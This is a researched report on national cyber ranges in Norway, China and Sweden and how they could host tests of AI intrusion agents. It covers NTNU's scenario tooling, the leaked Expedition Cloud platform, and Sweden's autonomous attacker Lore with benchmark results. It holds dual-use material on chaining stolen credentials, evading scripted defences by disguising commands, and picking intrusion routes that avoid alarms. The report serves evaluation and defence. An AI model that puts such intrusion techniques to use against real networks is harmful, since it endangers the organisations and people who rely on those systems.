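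NCL would be a practical place to start because it has GPUs, physical servers and a mandate to work with universities and industry. Singapore's AI Safety Institute would be the obvious partner for evaluating the models. A foreign tester should ask both organisations whether they already work together on AI agents and whether a joint project could include the data from CIDeX 2026.

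## What is the Norwegian Cyber Range, and what is it used for?

The Norwegian Cyber Range is in Gjøvik, north of Oslo. Like Singapore's NCL, it belongs to a university, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). Students there break into copies of company networks, and local officials practise running a municipality whose computers have stopped working. NTNU's researchers also study how to describe an exercise precisely enough for software to check the description, build the exercise and carry out the attacks.

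### A range that opened before it was finished

Prime Minister Erna Solberg opened the range in September 2018, according to NTNU's *Cyber*, but it was still in development. Norwegian SciTech News' *Practising cyber security gets easier* reported in 2019 that the developers had three years to produce a working prototype. The team included about 25 students, four doctoral students, three postdoctoral researchers and two professors, and the Norwegian Armed Forces cooperated on the project.

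Computerworld's *Øvingssenter for sikkerhet på NTNU Gjøvik* reported a government grant to finish the Norwegian Cyber Range's premises, one of several grants that year for better university teaching spaces. The premises were also to house NTNU's IT security section, so the people who would respond to an escaped attack should be close by. The government's 2019 national cyber security strategy includes the range among its measures, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *NTNU has a training arena for handling cyber attacks* (2022).

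NTNU's Center for Cyber and Information Security (CCIS) hosts the range. The centre is a partnership between public bodies, companies and the military, with more than 80 Norwegian and foreign partners. NTNU's *Center for Cyber and Information Security* also lists 130 researchers, but that number covers the centre's whole field, not the range's staff.

Outsiders had to wait several years for regular access. *Norwegian Cyber Range*, a slide presentation from April 2022 (Torseth, 2022), announced trial days for the centre's partners from May and one- or two-day exercises for everyone else from the autumn. Universities and colleges were to hold the first sector-wide exercise that September.

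NTNU doesn't publish the range's total capacity, but Torseth gives the size of three exercises:

| Exercise | Machines | Length | Participants | Time to design and build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into a company network | 75 | 48 hours | 25 | a week |
| Teams attack each other | 36 | 48 hours | 25 | a day |
| Red team against blue team | more than 400 | 28 days | 84 | a few hours |

The largest exercise took the least time to prepare, probably because it reused an earlier design. Four hundred machines are far fewer than the more than 6,000 on Finland's RGCE, but they are enough to give each of 17 groups its own network.

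### Technical exercises and crisis games

The range's developers planned exercises on three levels. At the infrastructure level, people attack and defend a realistic computer network. The digital value chain level covers how damage to one part of a network affects the parts that depend on it. At the community level, participants deal with the consequences for society, such as a region losing electricity or mobile phone service. NTNU says its community models can cover anything from a single business to a whole country and show how disruption spreads from one service to the next.

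An AI intruder would work at the infrastructure level. The community level could then help estimate the effects on a town if, for instance, the intruder took control of the water company's servers.

National competitions have used the infrastructure level. In the 2020 final of the Norwegian Cyber Security Challenge, for people aged 16 to 25, contestants had to break into a small organisation's network from outside, get through two more zones and change a specific file. In a separate event, five teams received identical networks and some time to fix the weaknesses. The organisers then connected the networks, and the teams attacked one another.

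In October 2021, Grethe Østby, a doctoral researcher at NTNU, ran a crisis management game as a trial for her dissertation on how well Norwegian emergency organisations can handle cyberattacks. In the scenario, an unknown attacker had broken into a large organisation in Innlandet, the county around Gjøvik. Master's students, exchange students and two researchers played the people in charge. Staff from the county governor's office, the Armed Forces, NTNU and Innlandet Hospital played the police security service, the press and the victims. Østby planned to use real organisations the next year.

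Municipalities have a strong reason to train. In January 2021, ransomware shut down the systems of Østre Toten municipality, including those for health records, payroll and schools. About half of Norway's municipalities say they lack critical expertise in information security, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *Why municipalities need to conduct more cybersecurity exercises* (2026).

Guro Bråten Olsborg, Østby and two colleagues interviewed employees of four municipalities a year after an exercise at the range. The municipalities had improved their routines and plans, and two had created new roles to coordinate their IT and crisis teams. Many participants had been wrong about which systems mattered most, and found out when they had to decide which service to restore first.

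Interviewing people a year later was a good choice, because enthusiasm on the day often fades. But the study covered only four municipalities and had no untrained comparison group. The attack on Østre Toten might have prompted some of the changes anyway.

The range still hosts crisis games of this kind. *News & Events* from NORCICS, a research centre at NTNU for the security of Norway's critical sectors, lists a tabletop exercise in Gjøvik in October 2025 on incidents that affect both security and physical safety. Tabletop exercises rely more on discussion than on machines, and NTNU has also worked with four national bodies on versions that organisations can run online.

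### What a review of 100 articles found

NTNU researchers Yamin, Katt and Gkioulos began by reviewing the published research on unclassified cyber ranges from 2002 to 2018 (*Cyber Ranges and Security Testbeds*, 2019). They searched five scientific databases, adding the terms "security testbed" and "security exercise" because "cyber range" alone returned too few results.

The search produced 385 entries, or 310 without duplicates, and following up citations brought the total to 341. The researchers then kept only articles that covered at least three of five topics: scenarios, monitoring, teams, scoring and management. This left 100 articles and excluded the many that only mentioned a testbed used for something else.

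The review sorted ranges by these topics and proposed a general architecture with six modules. The central module is the environment in which the scenario runs, and the other modules depend on it. The review also noted that an exercise usually takes between a few hours and a few days, while setting it up and testing it often takes months.

The review can't show what military ranges do in secret. It also left out several fields to keep the work manageable, including transport, drones and 5G networks, some of which now feature in exercises such as Singapore's CIDeX. It doesn't cover the period since language models became able to break into computer systems. Its finding on preparation time has held up better, as AISI's work on Zero Energy showed.

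### How software builds and checks a scenario

*Modeling and Executing Cyber Security Exercise Scenarios in Cyber Ranges* (Yamin and Katt, 2022) describes a way to shorten the preparation, using a language for describing a whole exercise and software that carries out the description. The description is a text file that covers the machines and networks, the weaknesses, the attackers, the defenders and the ordinary traffic.

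The software first translates the scenario into Datalog, a programming language made of facts and rules. Suppose the facts are that an outsider can reach the web server, that the web server has a flaw that gives an attacker control of it, and that the web server is connected to the database. One rule might be that an attacker who controls a machine can reach every machine connected to it. Datalog can then work out that the outsider can reach the database. If the scenario omitted that connection, the check would fail before anyone had built a machine.

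The system then creates the networks and machines on OpenStack, the cloud software that KYPO also uses. It installs the weaknesses and starts the imitation traffic. An attack program confirms that the weaknesses can be exploited, and the system then installs automated defenders on some machines.

The trial attack would be particularly useful for testing AI agents because it shows that an intruder can exploit the weaknesses, which isn't certain on a CYDER network.

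Yamin and Katt report that the system could build 400 machines, with weaknesses, attackers, defenders and traffic, in under 40 minutes "in the right conditions". At that speed, a tester could rebuild 17 company networks between rounds of runs in less time than a single run usually takes.

The language borrows from older projects. Its format resembles KYPO's, its logical check comes from the CRACK project, and its imitation attacks and traffic resemble those on the Swedish range CRATE. Yamin and Katt, who developed a competing system, argue that KYPO, CRACK and similar systems make it hard to change a network after building it and lack opponents who react. They also claim that the exercises improved participants' skills, but their evidence is surveys taken before and after, which measure how skilled people feel.

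### Scripted attackers and defenders

NTNU has also used automated attackers against students, although they were not AI intrusion agents. Yamin and Katt's *Use of Cyber Attack and defense agents in Cyber Ranges* describes an attack program that follows a plan written by a person. It scans the network, tries known weaknesses on chosen machines and logs the results. The researchers wanted attacks they could repeat exactly because human attackers all work differently, which makes it hard to assess trainees by one standard.

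They used it in a forensics exercise in which 84 students, in 17 groups, investigated networks that an intruder had already broken into, without knowing who had done it or how. The attack program had broken into two of the 17 networks. Human attackers apparently broke into the rest, so the figure reflects how the work was divided, not how often the program succeeds.

The defence program monitors the event logs of a Windows machine. When it detects an attacker's action that is on its list, it carries out the matching response, such as ending a process or closing a service. The organisers can shorten the list for beginners and lengthen it for experts.

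Yamin and Katt tested the defence program in two exercises, a 48-hour qualifying round with 17 people and part of an ethical hacking course with 84. Each group's network contained two machines with the same weaknesses, only one of which ran the defence program. The participants didn't know about the program, but they received extra points for changing a file on the machine that ran it.

This is a good design to copy for testing AI agents, because comparing the two machines within the same sandbox separates the effect of the defence from the agent's skill. The tester should vary which machine the agent is likely to find first, because practising on the unprotected machine will make the protected one easier for the agent.

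The defence program has two drawbacks for such a test. An attacker can get past it by disguising commands, as the researchers demonstrate, and a capable language model would probably know how. The program can also add new attacks to its list during an exercise, so a tester would have to restore the original list before every run, or later agents would face a stronger defence.

Because Yamin and Katt saw legal and ethical problems with attack programs that act on their own, they plan the attack steps in advance and have a person approve them before the program carries them out. This works for a script, whose steps are all known beforehand, but not for a language model, which chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one.

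NTNU doesn't appear to have published any test of AI intrusion agents on the range in 2025 or 2026. Its earlier work with AI concerned the exercises. Hannay, Stolpe and Yamin (2021) proposed using machine reasoning to design scenarios, run them and analyse the results.

### Could another range run the same test?

Suppose an AI agent takes over a company network in eight of ten runs at Gjøvik but only three of ten at Brno. The networks might differ, or one range might have better monitoring or slower machines. If both ranges could build the network from the same description, testers could rule out the first explanation and investigate the others.

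The 2022 language doesn't quite allow this. It identifies each operating system and some networks by codes from NTNU's own OpenStack installation that mean nothing on another cloud. Anyone repeating the test elsewhere would also have to copy the system images and change the codes. The newer scenario language, which NTNU developed with its Estonian partners for the Open Cyber Range, handles this better because it refers to packages by name and version.

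Most developers have so far written their own scenario formats. In *An Ontology-Based Framework for Cyber Range Representation*, Kampourakis, Takaronis and colleagues (2026) list at least four earlier scenario languages or file formats, including NTNU's. They found that only one previous project had produced a formal model of the knowledge involved, and it covered scenarios but not the ranges that run them.

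The four NTNU researchers therefore built an ontology for whole ranges, which is a formal, software-readable description of the kinds of things in a range and how they relate. It covers the decisions behind a range, such as its purpose and type of infrastructure, as well as what its parts do and what information they hold. The researchers tested it by describing one existing range and checking that software could answer questions about that range.

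If several ranges published such descriptions, a tester could search them for a range that runs parallel sandboxes, keeps full logs and has GPUs. Software could also find contradictions, such as a range that offers a service without the equipment for it. The accuracy of the descriptions would depend on the people who wrote them, and one example is weak evidence that the format works for all ranges, as intended. The paper, from February 2026, has not been peer-reviewed.

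Even with a shared scenario and a shared description of the ranges, small differences between the copies would remain. To help find them, testers could run NTNU's scripted attacker on both copies before the AI agent starts. If it gets through on only one, the copies differ in a way that matters for the test.

### The merits and costs of university hosting

The Norwegian Cyber Range is unusually easy to learn from because university researchers need to publish. NTNU has published how its attack and defence programs work, how large its student exercises were and what went into its scenario language. CCDCOE publishes far less about Crossed Swords. The Norwegian Cyber Range also offers researchers access to its infrastructure, and its *What is NCR?* lists businesses and public institutions among the users.

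NTNU also runs an OpenStack cloud in Gjøvik for teaching and research, where a user can get a whole project and set up their own networks, routers and machines. An outsider would need a partner at the university, but could use the cloud to prepare a scenario before asking for time on the range. It would be a poor place to let an AI agent run freely, though, because other users share it.

University hosting also makes capacity uncertain. Much of the range's work has come from doctoral projects and fixed-term grants. The three-year Open Cyber Range grant, for example, paid for work on the scenario language. NORCICS, which uses the range in its projects, planned a June 2026 workshop on its own continuation, probably because its current funding is running out. A tester who wants to compare this year's models with those of 2029 would need to know who will still be there to rebuild the scenario.

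The range's website has no terms of use, prices or rules for attacks that run without human direction. Under NTNU's general IT rules, users may be liable for violations and must immediately report anything that could threaten the university's systems. But a user may not know what is happening on their account while an AI agent runs unattended. NTNU would also have to decide who counts as the user: the researcher who started the agent, the company that developed the model, or the staff member who granted access.

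## What are China's cyber ranges for, and how is that known?

China has far more cyber ranges than Norway, but foreigners know them mainly from state media, job advertisements, company announcements, American indictments and sanctions, and one large leak. Norway's range is easier to study because its university publishes so much about it. Like ranges elsewhere, many Chinese ranges train students, test products, and prepare utilities and city governments for attacks. Several also have links to the military or the security services. The strongest evidence that a Chinese company built a range to rehearse attacks on other countries comes from the leak, which journalists reported in early 2026.

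### Ranges in 19 provinces

The Chinese Academy of Sciences established the country's first publicly acknowledged national range in 2010, but its location and results remain unknown. *Downrange* (Cary, 2022), a survey for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that 19 of China's 34 provinces (including Hong Kong and large cities such as Beijing) had built ranges or were building them by 2022. The count doesn't separate finished ranges from unfinished ones, and it is now four years old.

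Provincial and city governments paid for many of these ranges, while the central government signalled what it wanted. In July 2021 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft three-year plan that called for ranges to train the defenders of "smart cities", where connected cars, buses and cameras send data to one central system. At least six Chinese cities and regions had already built such ranges since 2016. Officials increasingly want these ranges to be "digital twins", which copy the city's actual network instead of a typical one. A digital twin helps a city's defenders but would also be valuable to a foreign intruder.

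Universities buy range services for their students, and some companies specialise in training power grid operators. Cary left out these general-purpose ranges and examined five with ties to the military or the security services, so the five are not typical of ranges in the 19 provinces.

| Range | In the public record | Cary's inference |
|---|---|---|
| National Big Data Cyber Range, Guiyang | National attack and defence exercises, emulated industrial equipment | Exercises could produce data for training AI |
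| Guangcheng City, Chengdu | Yearly contest over simulated power, transport and water systems | Officials hope other cities will copy it |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | Supercomputer, several ranges, military partners | The army may rehearse attacks there, with AI helping to plan them |
| Zhejiang Lab | Research on attacking and defending industrial systems | Significant work is under way for several interested parties, including the military |
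| Space scenario of the state arms company CASIC | Use by civilian teams at a 2021 contest | CASIC's institutes probably use it for research all year |

The information in the middle column comes mostly from Chinese official publications and companies' own statements. A provincial laboratory seeking more funding has good reason to list impressive partners and equipment.

Industrial equipment is also weak evidence of an intention to attack. Locked Shields uses Siemens controllers, and Singapore lets researchers attack working water plants. A copy of a foreign control system would be stronger evidence, since a power company needs a copy of its own system for defence. The survey found no Chinese document that described copying a foreign network. It found a 2019 grant to Guangzhou University and a military university to develop a way of measuring how well malware works inside a range, which could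 help an attacker choose a weapon or a defender choose antivirus software.

Cary found no sign that China had carried out a destructive cyberattack on another country's infrastructure, and suggested that this might reflect policy more than a lack of ability. *Here to stay*, from the German China research institute MERICS, also reports no disruptive attacks so far and counts the ranges among the capabilities that China could later use for disruption. The absence of attacks doesn't show whether China is holding back or lacks the ability.

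### Peng Cheng Laboratory

Peng Cheng Laboratory opened in Shenzhen in 2019 with money from the city and from Guangdong province. It supplies computing power to research groups in many fields. Its supercomputer, Cloudbrain-II, provided the computing power to train PanGu, a Chinese language model, and by one estimate was about half as fast as Japan's Fugaku. The laboratory also hosts ranges for industrial control systems, smart cars, cybersecurity development and AI. The Chinese security company Qi An Xin won the contract to build the AI range.

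Peng Cheng Laboratory lists 21 universities, 13 research organisations and 25 companies as partners. They include the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which shares a site with a PLA base. In 2017 Shanghai Jiao Tong agreed to help the PLA's cyber branch at the time develop "new combat forces". Li Jianhua, a professor there who is associated with Peng Cheng, runs an army-affiliated laboratory that studies the use of AI for attack and defence.

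Cary concludes from these facts that the army may practise offensive operations at Peng Cheng. Elsewhere the survey states this more firmly and describes state hacking teams as likely users. "May" fits the evidence better, because the list of 59 partners shows only who could use the laboratory, and the survey describes no army exercise there.

The name "AI range" is also ambiguous. The ministry's draft plan called for "AI security cyber ranges", which could mean ranges for testing whether AI products are secure. If Peng Cheng's AI range is one of these, the AI would be the target, as it probably was on Singapore's cloud testbed in 2024. But if the ranges can use the supercomputer, Peng Cheng, unlike StarBED, has enough computing power to run a large model next to its target. That would make tests of AI intruders practical there, though it isn't evidence that anyone has run them.

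### The National Big Data Cyber Range

Construction of the Guiyang range, in south-west China, began in 2015 as a local project, and the range opened a year later. It occupies four buildings. After two years of contests and partnerships, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the central internet regulator, gave it national status. More than 120 technology businesses have since moved near it, and Qihoo 360, one of the country's biggest security companies, has an office in the surrounding park.

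The purpose of this range is better documented than that of Peng Cheng. According to a magazine affiliated with the industry ministry, it has played a part in "national offensive and defensive exercises" and in testing products. Another ministry publication mentions facilities that emulate industrial hardware. Students can also earn security certificates at the range, and the state body that oversees the defence industry has praised it for bringing the military and civilians together.

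None of this shows who played the attackers, whose networks they attacked or what they learned. Technical details are scarce. One of the few publications from the range mentions using AI to plan attacks on computer networks but doesn't explain how. Cary suggests that exercises there could also produce training data for AI models, and calls the idea speculative.

### Range companies accused of hacking

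Private companies build many of China's ranges. In *Simulation Meets Reality*, a talk at a 2025 security conference, Danowski and Benincasa identified 120 Chinese companies that provide ranges or live-fire exercises, using company directories, business records, job advertisements, university websites and interviews in little-known publications. Three of the companies, i-SOON, Sichuan Silence and Integrity Tech, faced US indictments or sanctions between late 2024 and early 2025. The US government alleged that they supported or had links to hacking groups that targeted American government and infrastructure systems.

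Integrity Tech is the most important of the three for ranges. It won a contract to build a range at the National Cybersecurity Center in Wuhan, then expanded across the country, and it supplies many utility companies. In September 2024 the FBI announced it had seized a botnet that Integrity Tech ran. American agencies linked the botnet to a hacking group called Flax Typhoon and said it had affected more than 260,000 devices by June of that year.

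The evidence on i-SOON includes leaked company files. Krebs on Security's *New leak shows business side of China’s APT menace* (2024) reports that experts who reviewed the files thought they were legitimate, and that i-SOON worked closely with the military and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. RUSI, a British defence think tank, says the heads of i-SOON and Integrity Tech both belong to a group of Chinese hackers it calls the Red 40.

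Danowski and Benincasa call the range services of all three companies a "key seedbed" for China's offensive talent. The overlap between the range business and the hacking business is real, but it doesn't show that the ranges caused the hacking. Both businesses need people who can break into networks, so a company that employs them could easily end up in both. The American cases also concern only three of the 120 providers.

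### The 54 recurring contests

Hacking contests need a network to run on, which the range companies supply. In *Capture the (red) flag*, a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Cary and Benincasa (2024) found 129 contests in China since 2004. Of the 54 that recur every year, 51 are capture-the-flag contests, two reward players for breaking into products through previously unknown flaws, and one combines both types.

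Integrity Tech ran the range for at least 26 of the 52 recurring events with a capture-the-flag element. Most of the others used ranges from CyberPeace, a company in Nanjing, or their own ranges. The exact split is uncertain because Cary and Benincasa list the XCTF league among Integrity Tech's events, whereas the business site EqualOcean describes CyberPeace as the league's operator. The two companies may have served different rounds.

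The contests are large, with more than 35,000 people taking part in one year of the Wangding Cup, which the Ministry of Public Security sponsors. Totals over several years are less reliable because they count returning students as new participants each year, and because Cary and Benincasa had to estimate attendance for years without data.

State sponsorship of contests became more systematic in 2018, when the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security issued a notice encouraging ministries to promote them. The notice also required competitors to report the flaws they found to the authorities. A later, wider rule makes companies and researchers submit flaws to the government before they tell the vendor who could fix them, according to *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress.

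Sponsors can also use the contests to recruit. A bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, helped establish one contest whose semi-finalists go into a national talent database. Cary and Benincasa found little about what the database is used for, and thought it might never have become operational.

Chengdu's Peak Geek contest, held on the Guangcheng City range, comes closest to a national exercise. In 2021 more than 30 teams competed for 32 hours. Integrity Tech's technical chief said the participants included PLA teams, utilities and civilian groups. An intelligence ministry publication introduced the contest by comparing it with Locked Shields, but the teams in Chengdu fought one another for control of the simulated city, while blue teams in Locked Shields may not attack anyone.

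A range provider can record everything contestants do. Cary and Benincasa argue that the security services could use such records to learn how attackers get in and how defenders respond. They also argue that Integrity Tech's range business probably made the company's own hacking more effective, though they concede that the extent is unclear. They cite no case of a technique being taken from a contest's records and used against a real target.

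Their most striking example, the Zhujian Cup, may not have used a range at all. About 200 students from 29 universities took part on 30 and 31 December 2023. Organisers made them fill in a political background form and sign a promise to keep quiet, delete any data they had taken, remove their backdoors and avoid damaging the target. A contest on a closed range needs none of this, since the organisers can delete the machines. The Zhujian Cup had no known range provider, and no participant seems to have written about it publicly.

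Cary and Benincasa therefore suspect that the students attacked a real intelligence target, but acknowledge there is no conclusive proof. A more ordinary explanation is that a Chinese agency or company agreed to let students test its live network, in which case it would have wanted the same promises. The holiday weekend fits either explanation, because foreign security teams would be short-staffed and the students would have no classes.

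### Expedition Cloud

The most revealing leak concerns CyberPeace, a company founded in 2013 that started out running contests and began selling ranges in 2016. According to EqualOcean's 2020 profile, it had nearly 1,000 clients in Asia, Europe, South America and Africa, including defence and public security bodies.

The specialist blog NetAskari first reported on the leaked files in *Critical strike*. Its author is the security researcher Marc Hofer, according to Yee (2026), in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers*. The Record, the news service of the security company Recorded Future, followed with a fuller assessment in *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors’ critical infrastructure*. The files were on an unprotected server, which seems to have collected them from a developer's malware-infected computer. They include source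 code, an installation manual, network diagrams, work reports and photographs of a paper document setting out the customer's requirements.

The files describe a training platform called Expedition Cloud, designed around 2021. The customer wanted it to support 300 users and 10,000 simultaneous connections. It was to have a library of templates for copying the networks of China's "main operational opponents in the South China Sea and Indochina directions", in The Record's translation. NetAskari translates "main operational opponents" as "major adversaries". The copies were to cover power, energy transmission, transport and smart-home systems. The requirements also name widely used network and security equipment from Cisco, Fortinet, WatchGuard and Juniper.

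In an exercise, a reconnaissance group explores a copied network and notes which systems it can reach. An attack group then uses those notes to choose an entry point and a route to its objective. The platform records network traffic, machine activity and the operators' decisions, so analysts can replay the whole attack and compare it with another team's attempt on the same copy. In the files, these records are the main product of an exercise, ahead of the skills the operators gain.

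This design would meet several requirements for testing AI intrusion agents. Templates let testers rerun the same scenario, and the logs are more complete than KYPO's. The logs also sit on an inner network, behind devices that let data through only one way, so an intruder in the practice area would find them hard to reach.

The outer part of the system is harder to explain. It was to include 200 computers around the world, each with a public internet address, and hidden connections to stop outsiders from tracing attacks. A closed range has no attacks for outsiders to trace. The trainees may have connected from many places and wanted to avoid notice, or the customer may have wanted to use the same equipment for real operations. NetAskari found little documentation of the hidden connections in the files, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

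### Are the files genuine, and what do they prove?

The experts The Record consulted were highly confident that the files are authentic because of the volume, complexity and variety of the technical material. The files contain small code corrections, ordinary debugging work and developers' reports, and they were on the server beside the private files of the developer and his wife. A forger would have had to invent all of this and keep it consistent.

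NetAskari also checked some of the internet addresses in the files. The machines were still online in China, and one address had once been linked to a police domain in Sichuan province. This is evidence from outside the files, but addresses can change hands, and NetAskari couldn't tell whether this one still had any connection to the system.

It isn't certain who ordered the system. NetAskari names the Ministry of Public Security, partly because the files include a contact list for one of its research departments. But the requirements have no letterhead, stamp or signature, and The Record says the documents don't identify the customer. Experts it consulted suggested that the customer could have been army units or regional offices of the police or intelligence ministries. CyberPeace might also have sold the system to several of them. The experts thought the state must have been involved in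 some way. "We don't see the purchase order, but we see what they built," said Dakota Cary, who wrote the 2022 survey and now works for the security company SentinelOne.

It's also unclear whether anyone used the finished system as the customer intended. The Record's headline says the documents show China rehearsing attacks, but the article says only that China "appears" to be doing so. Corrections and an installation manual are good evidence that the software existed. Proving a rehearsal would take more, such as logs of an exercise against a template of a particular foreign network. Neither The Record nor NetAskari's first article reports any such logs, names a country whose network CyberPeace copied, or connects the platform to a real attack.

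The two accounts differ on whether the platform has a role for defenders. The Record found none specified, but NetAskari reproduces a diagram that lists "red/blue team confrontations" alongside individual training, team training and vulnerability research, so the platform could probably host ordinary exercises too. The templates are stronger evidence of an offensive purpose than the reported lack of a defender role, because a police force has little need to defend a foreign power grid.

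Allar Vallaots, the chief operating officer of Estonia's CR14, also reviewed the material. He thought the strict separation between parts of the network pointed to classified work or real operational tools, and to rehearsal more than training. He knows how to build a classified range, but CR14 has one too, and that alone is not evidence that Estonia is planning an attack.

CyberPeace didn't answer the questions The Record sent it in English and Chinese, and the Chinese embassy in London didn't answer either. The article quotes the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, who said that China opposes hacking and fights it in accordance with the law. But he was responding to a British accusation against Chinese companies, so his statement isn't a denial that the files are genuine.

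Much of the public analysis comes from a few people. Cary wrote the 2022 survey, Cary and Benincasa counted the contests, and Benincasa and Danowski gave the talk on range companies. The Record quotes all three on Expedition Cloud. They know the Chinese sources well, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be. NetAskari and The Record both relied on leaked files from the same project, so their reports corroborate each other less than reports based on two independent leaks would.

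Other leaks make the general picture more plausible but don't fill these gaps. DomainTools' *The Knownsec Leak* describes another Chinese security company that sold defensive services in public while working for the security and military apparatus. Other contractors like CyberPeace make a state customer more believable, but they don't show which state customer ordered Expedition Cloud. In a separate case, a seller offered data supposedly from a supercomputing centre in Tianjin. Experts thought the samples looked genuine, but Yee reports that CNN couldn't verify where the data came from.

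### Chinese research on AI attackers

In a 2018 article, Peng Cheng's Li Jianhua called for ranges that let operators copy a network quickly, which Cary notes would help them plan attacks. Li also recommended isolating the range so that its sensitive data can be destroyed completely. He suggested using AI to help defenders detect intrusions and to support decisions while the range is running, neither of which involves an AI breaking in by itself.

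Other Chinese researchers have worked on attack graphs, which map the moves an intruder could make through a network. For example, an intruder might be able to reach the server that manages staff accounts in two moves, each with a 20% chance of setting off an alarm, or in four moves with a 5% chance each. If the risks are independent, the intruder would go unnoticed 64% of the time on the short route and 81% on the long one, so a careful intruder would take the long one. Small networks are easy to work out by hand, but a large one can have far too many routes to compare.

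Some researchers therefore use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many routes and gradually comes to prefer those that work. It might earn points for reaching the target and lose them for each alarm it sets off. This takes many attempts, so a range that can rebuild the same network would be useful. Detailed logs of human attacks could also help. Cary told The Record that the ultimate aim of collecting such data was to automate attacks, and Vallaots compared the approach to a chess computer that tries different moves until it finds the best one.

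The Record points out that the comparison with chess has limits, because chess has fixed rules and a clear result, while a real network contains software and people that nobody has fully described. A program that has learned the best route through a copy of a network may fail on the original if the owner has since replaced one server. The Expedition Cloud files, as The Record and NetAskari describe them, contain no AI attacker. The experts infer that the platform would lead to one from what its logs could be used for.

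Finding software flaws is closer to an intruder's skills than planning routes is. Zhejiang Lab and a university at the National Cybersecurity Center agreed to study how AI can find such flaws, which is also the focus of China's Robot Hacking Games. But a program that finds flaws can't carry out a whole intrusion, and neither can a route planner, which must be given a map of the network. None of the Chinese publications in Cary's survey describes a test of an AI intrusion agent on a range. This is unsurprising, since the survey appeared in September 2022, before language models could do this kind of work.

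## Have automated or AI attackers been run on national ranges?

Yes, automated attackers have been run on national ranges, and Sweden has published results from hundreds of test runs on its own. The Swedish attacker chooses its own moves but isn't a language model. There is much less evidence on AI intrusion agents. Singapore's CIDeX exercise used them in 2026 but published no detailed results, and the most detailed account of a language model operating against active defenders comes from a company's range. State projects in Belgium, Switzerland and Estonia have announced goals and budgets for AI attackers but no test results.

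### Sweden's Lore and the CRATE range

NTNU's attack program in Gjøvik follows a plan written by a person. The Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) has automated more of the attack on CRATE, a range it has used since 2008 for technical tests and for national and international exercises. An early FOI tool, SVED, carried out attacks that an experimenter had designed in advance, but its newer tool, Lore, chooses the next step itself.

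Lore first uses rules to work out which actions are possible. If it has stolen a password, for example, it can try to log in to other machines. Machine-learning models then rank these actions. Lore can choose from roughly 6,000 techniques, all from open-source tools. On CRATE it can also send deceptive emails automatically, probably because the range has simulated staff to open them.

FOI wanted such a tool because human attackers are expensive. Holm and Helgeson of FOI estimate in *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators* that a large exercise such as Locked Shields can involve a hundred attackers who each spend weeks on it. Lore has attacked professional security analysts in Swedish exercises, and Holm and Helgeson know of no other tool that has fully automated the attackers' work in this way.

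In November and December 2024, the researchers compared Lore with three free tools that need no human guidance. They made four copies of a network of 56 machines so all the tools could run at the same time. Each test lasted six hours, and they restored every machine to a saved state before the next one. The starting point varied from an ordinary user's Windows account to full control of a Linux machine. The table gives the averages from 283 tests.

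| Tool | Machines found (of 56) | Machines broken into (of 55) | Accounts with a stolen password or password hash (of 134) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lore | 56 | 53 | 106 |
| Caldera | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Infection Monkey | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Deep Exploit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(A password hash is a scrambled form of the password, which an attacker can sometimes crack or use directly.)

Lore usually needed about three hours to take over nearly the whole network. The other tools soon got stuck because they couldn't combine enough different steps, such as stealing a password on one machine, cracking it and using it on another.

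Holm and Helgeson acknowledge that the comparison favoured Lore. FOI developed Lore, which had already run on similar networks. Caldera's users normally add their own attack steps, and Infection Monkey had only 13 modules. The machines had no antivirus software, and nobody responded to the monitoring system's alerts. Lore therefore achieved its 97% success rate against a passive network, as in AISI's tests on The Last Ones.

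Holm and Helgeson left out tools based on language models because the ones they considered still needed an expert to guide them. They expect that to change and are adding language models to Lore for tasks with no general solution, such as finding a flaw in an organisation's in-house script.

### How well do people defend against Lore?

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) used Lore to test defenders on CRATE. Most of the team worked at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. The test network had 37 machines and copied an organisation's systems for maintenance, spare parts and salaries. Simulated staff exchanged emails, opened files and logged in to other machines.

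Lore attacked for two hours, about the time it needs to reach its goals when no one is defending the network. In some runs it went almost directly for the payroll server, and in others it explored the network more freely. It started on a machine that the defenders couldn't see or control, so they could contain it but never remove it.

The defenders could only switch a machine off or block traffic between it and other parts of the network. Each machine had ratings from 1 to 5 for how important it was to keep its data secret, unaltered and available. At every step, a defender lost points for each machine that Lore controlled and each one that the defender had switched off or isolated. Switching everything off would therefore stop Lore but give the defender a very low score.

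Two of the defenders were programs trained by reinforcement learning, one with false alarms added to its training. A third program acted on every alert. Five people with experience in log analysis also took part, three against the direct attack and two against the exploring one. The table shows the average points lost in runs with simulated staff, so lower numbers are better.

| Defender | Direct attack | Exploring attack |
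|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |
| Trained program, with false alarms in training | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Program that acts on every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Trained program, without false alarms in training | 13,205 | 14,270 |

When Lore took the direct route, having no defender worked better than any defensive program, because Lore broke into few valuable machines and the programs switched off many healthy ones. Human defenders did about as well as no defender. Against the exploring attack, human defenders did far better than any program.

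The damage Lore did matters more than the total score when testing an attacker. Human defenders reduced that damage by 83% when Lore explored, but by only 26% when it went straight for its target. An intruder that touches fewer machines probably gives defenders fewer clues, although a test with five people is too small to measure the difference precisely. The defenders' two drastic actions also left them little room for a cleverer response.

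In the direct attack, the simulated staff's everyday activity raised the defending programs' losses by 80–109%, mainly because of false alarms. A tester who leaves out such activity would overestimate automated defenders and therefore underestimate how far an AI intruder could get in a working company.

The programs were trained in a simulator for two million steps. On CRATE, where each step took 30 seconds, the same training would have lasted almost two years with a single network. Training any attacker by trial and error on a real range would be slow for the same reason.

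The experiment's 134 runs amount to about two weeks of continuous work for one copy of the network, including half an hour at the start of each run for the restored network to settle. Lore recorded which of its own actions succeeded, so the researchers didn't have to reconstruct the attack from the defenders' logs. The experiment meets several of the eight requirements for testing AI intruders, including clean rebuilds, full logs and active defenders.

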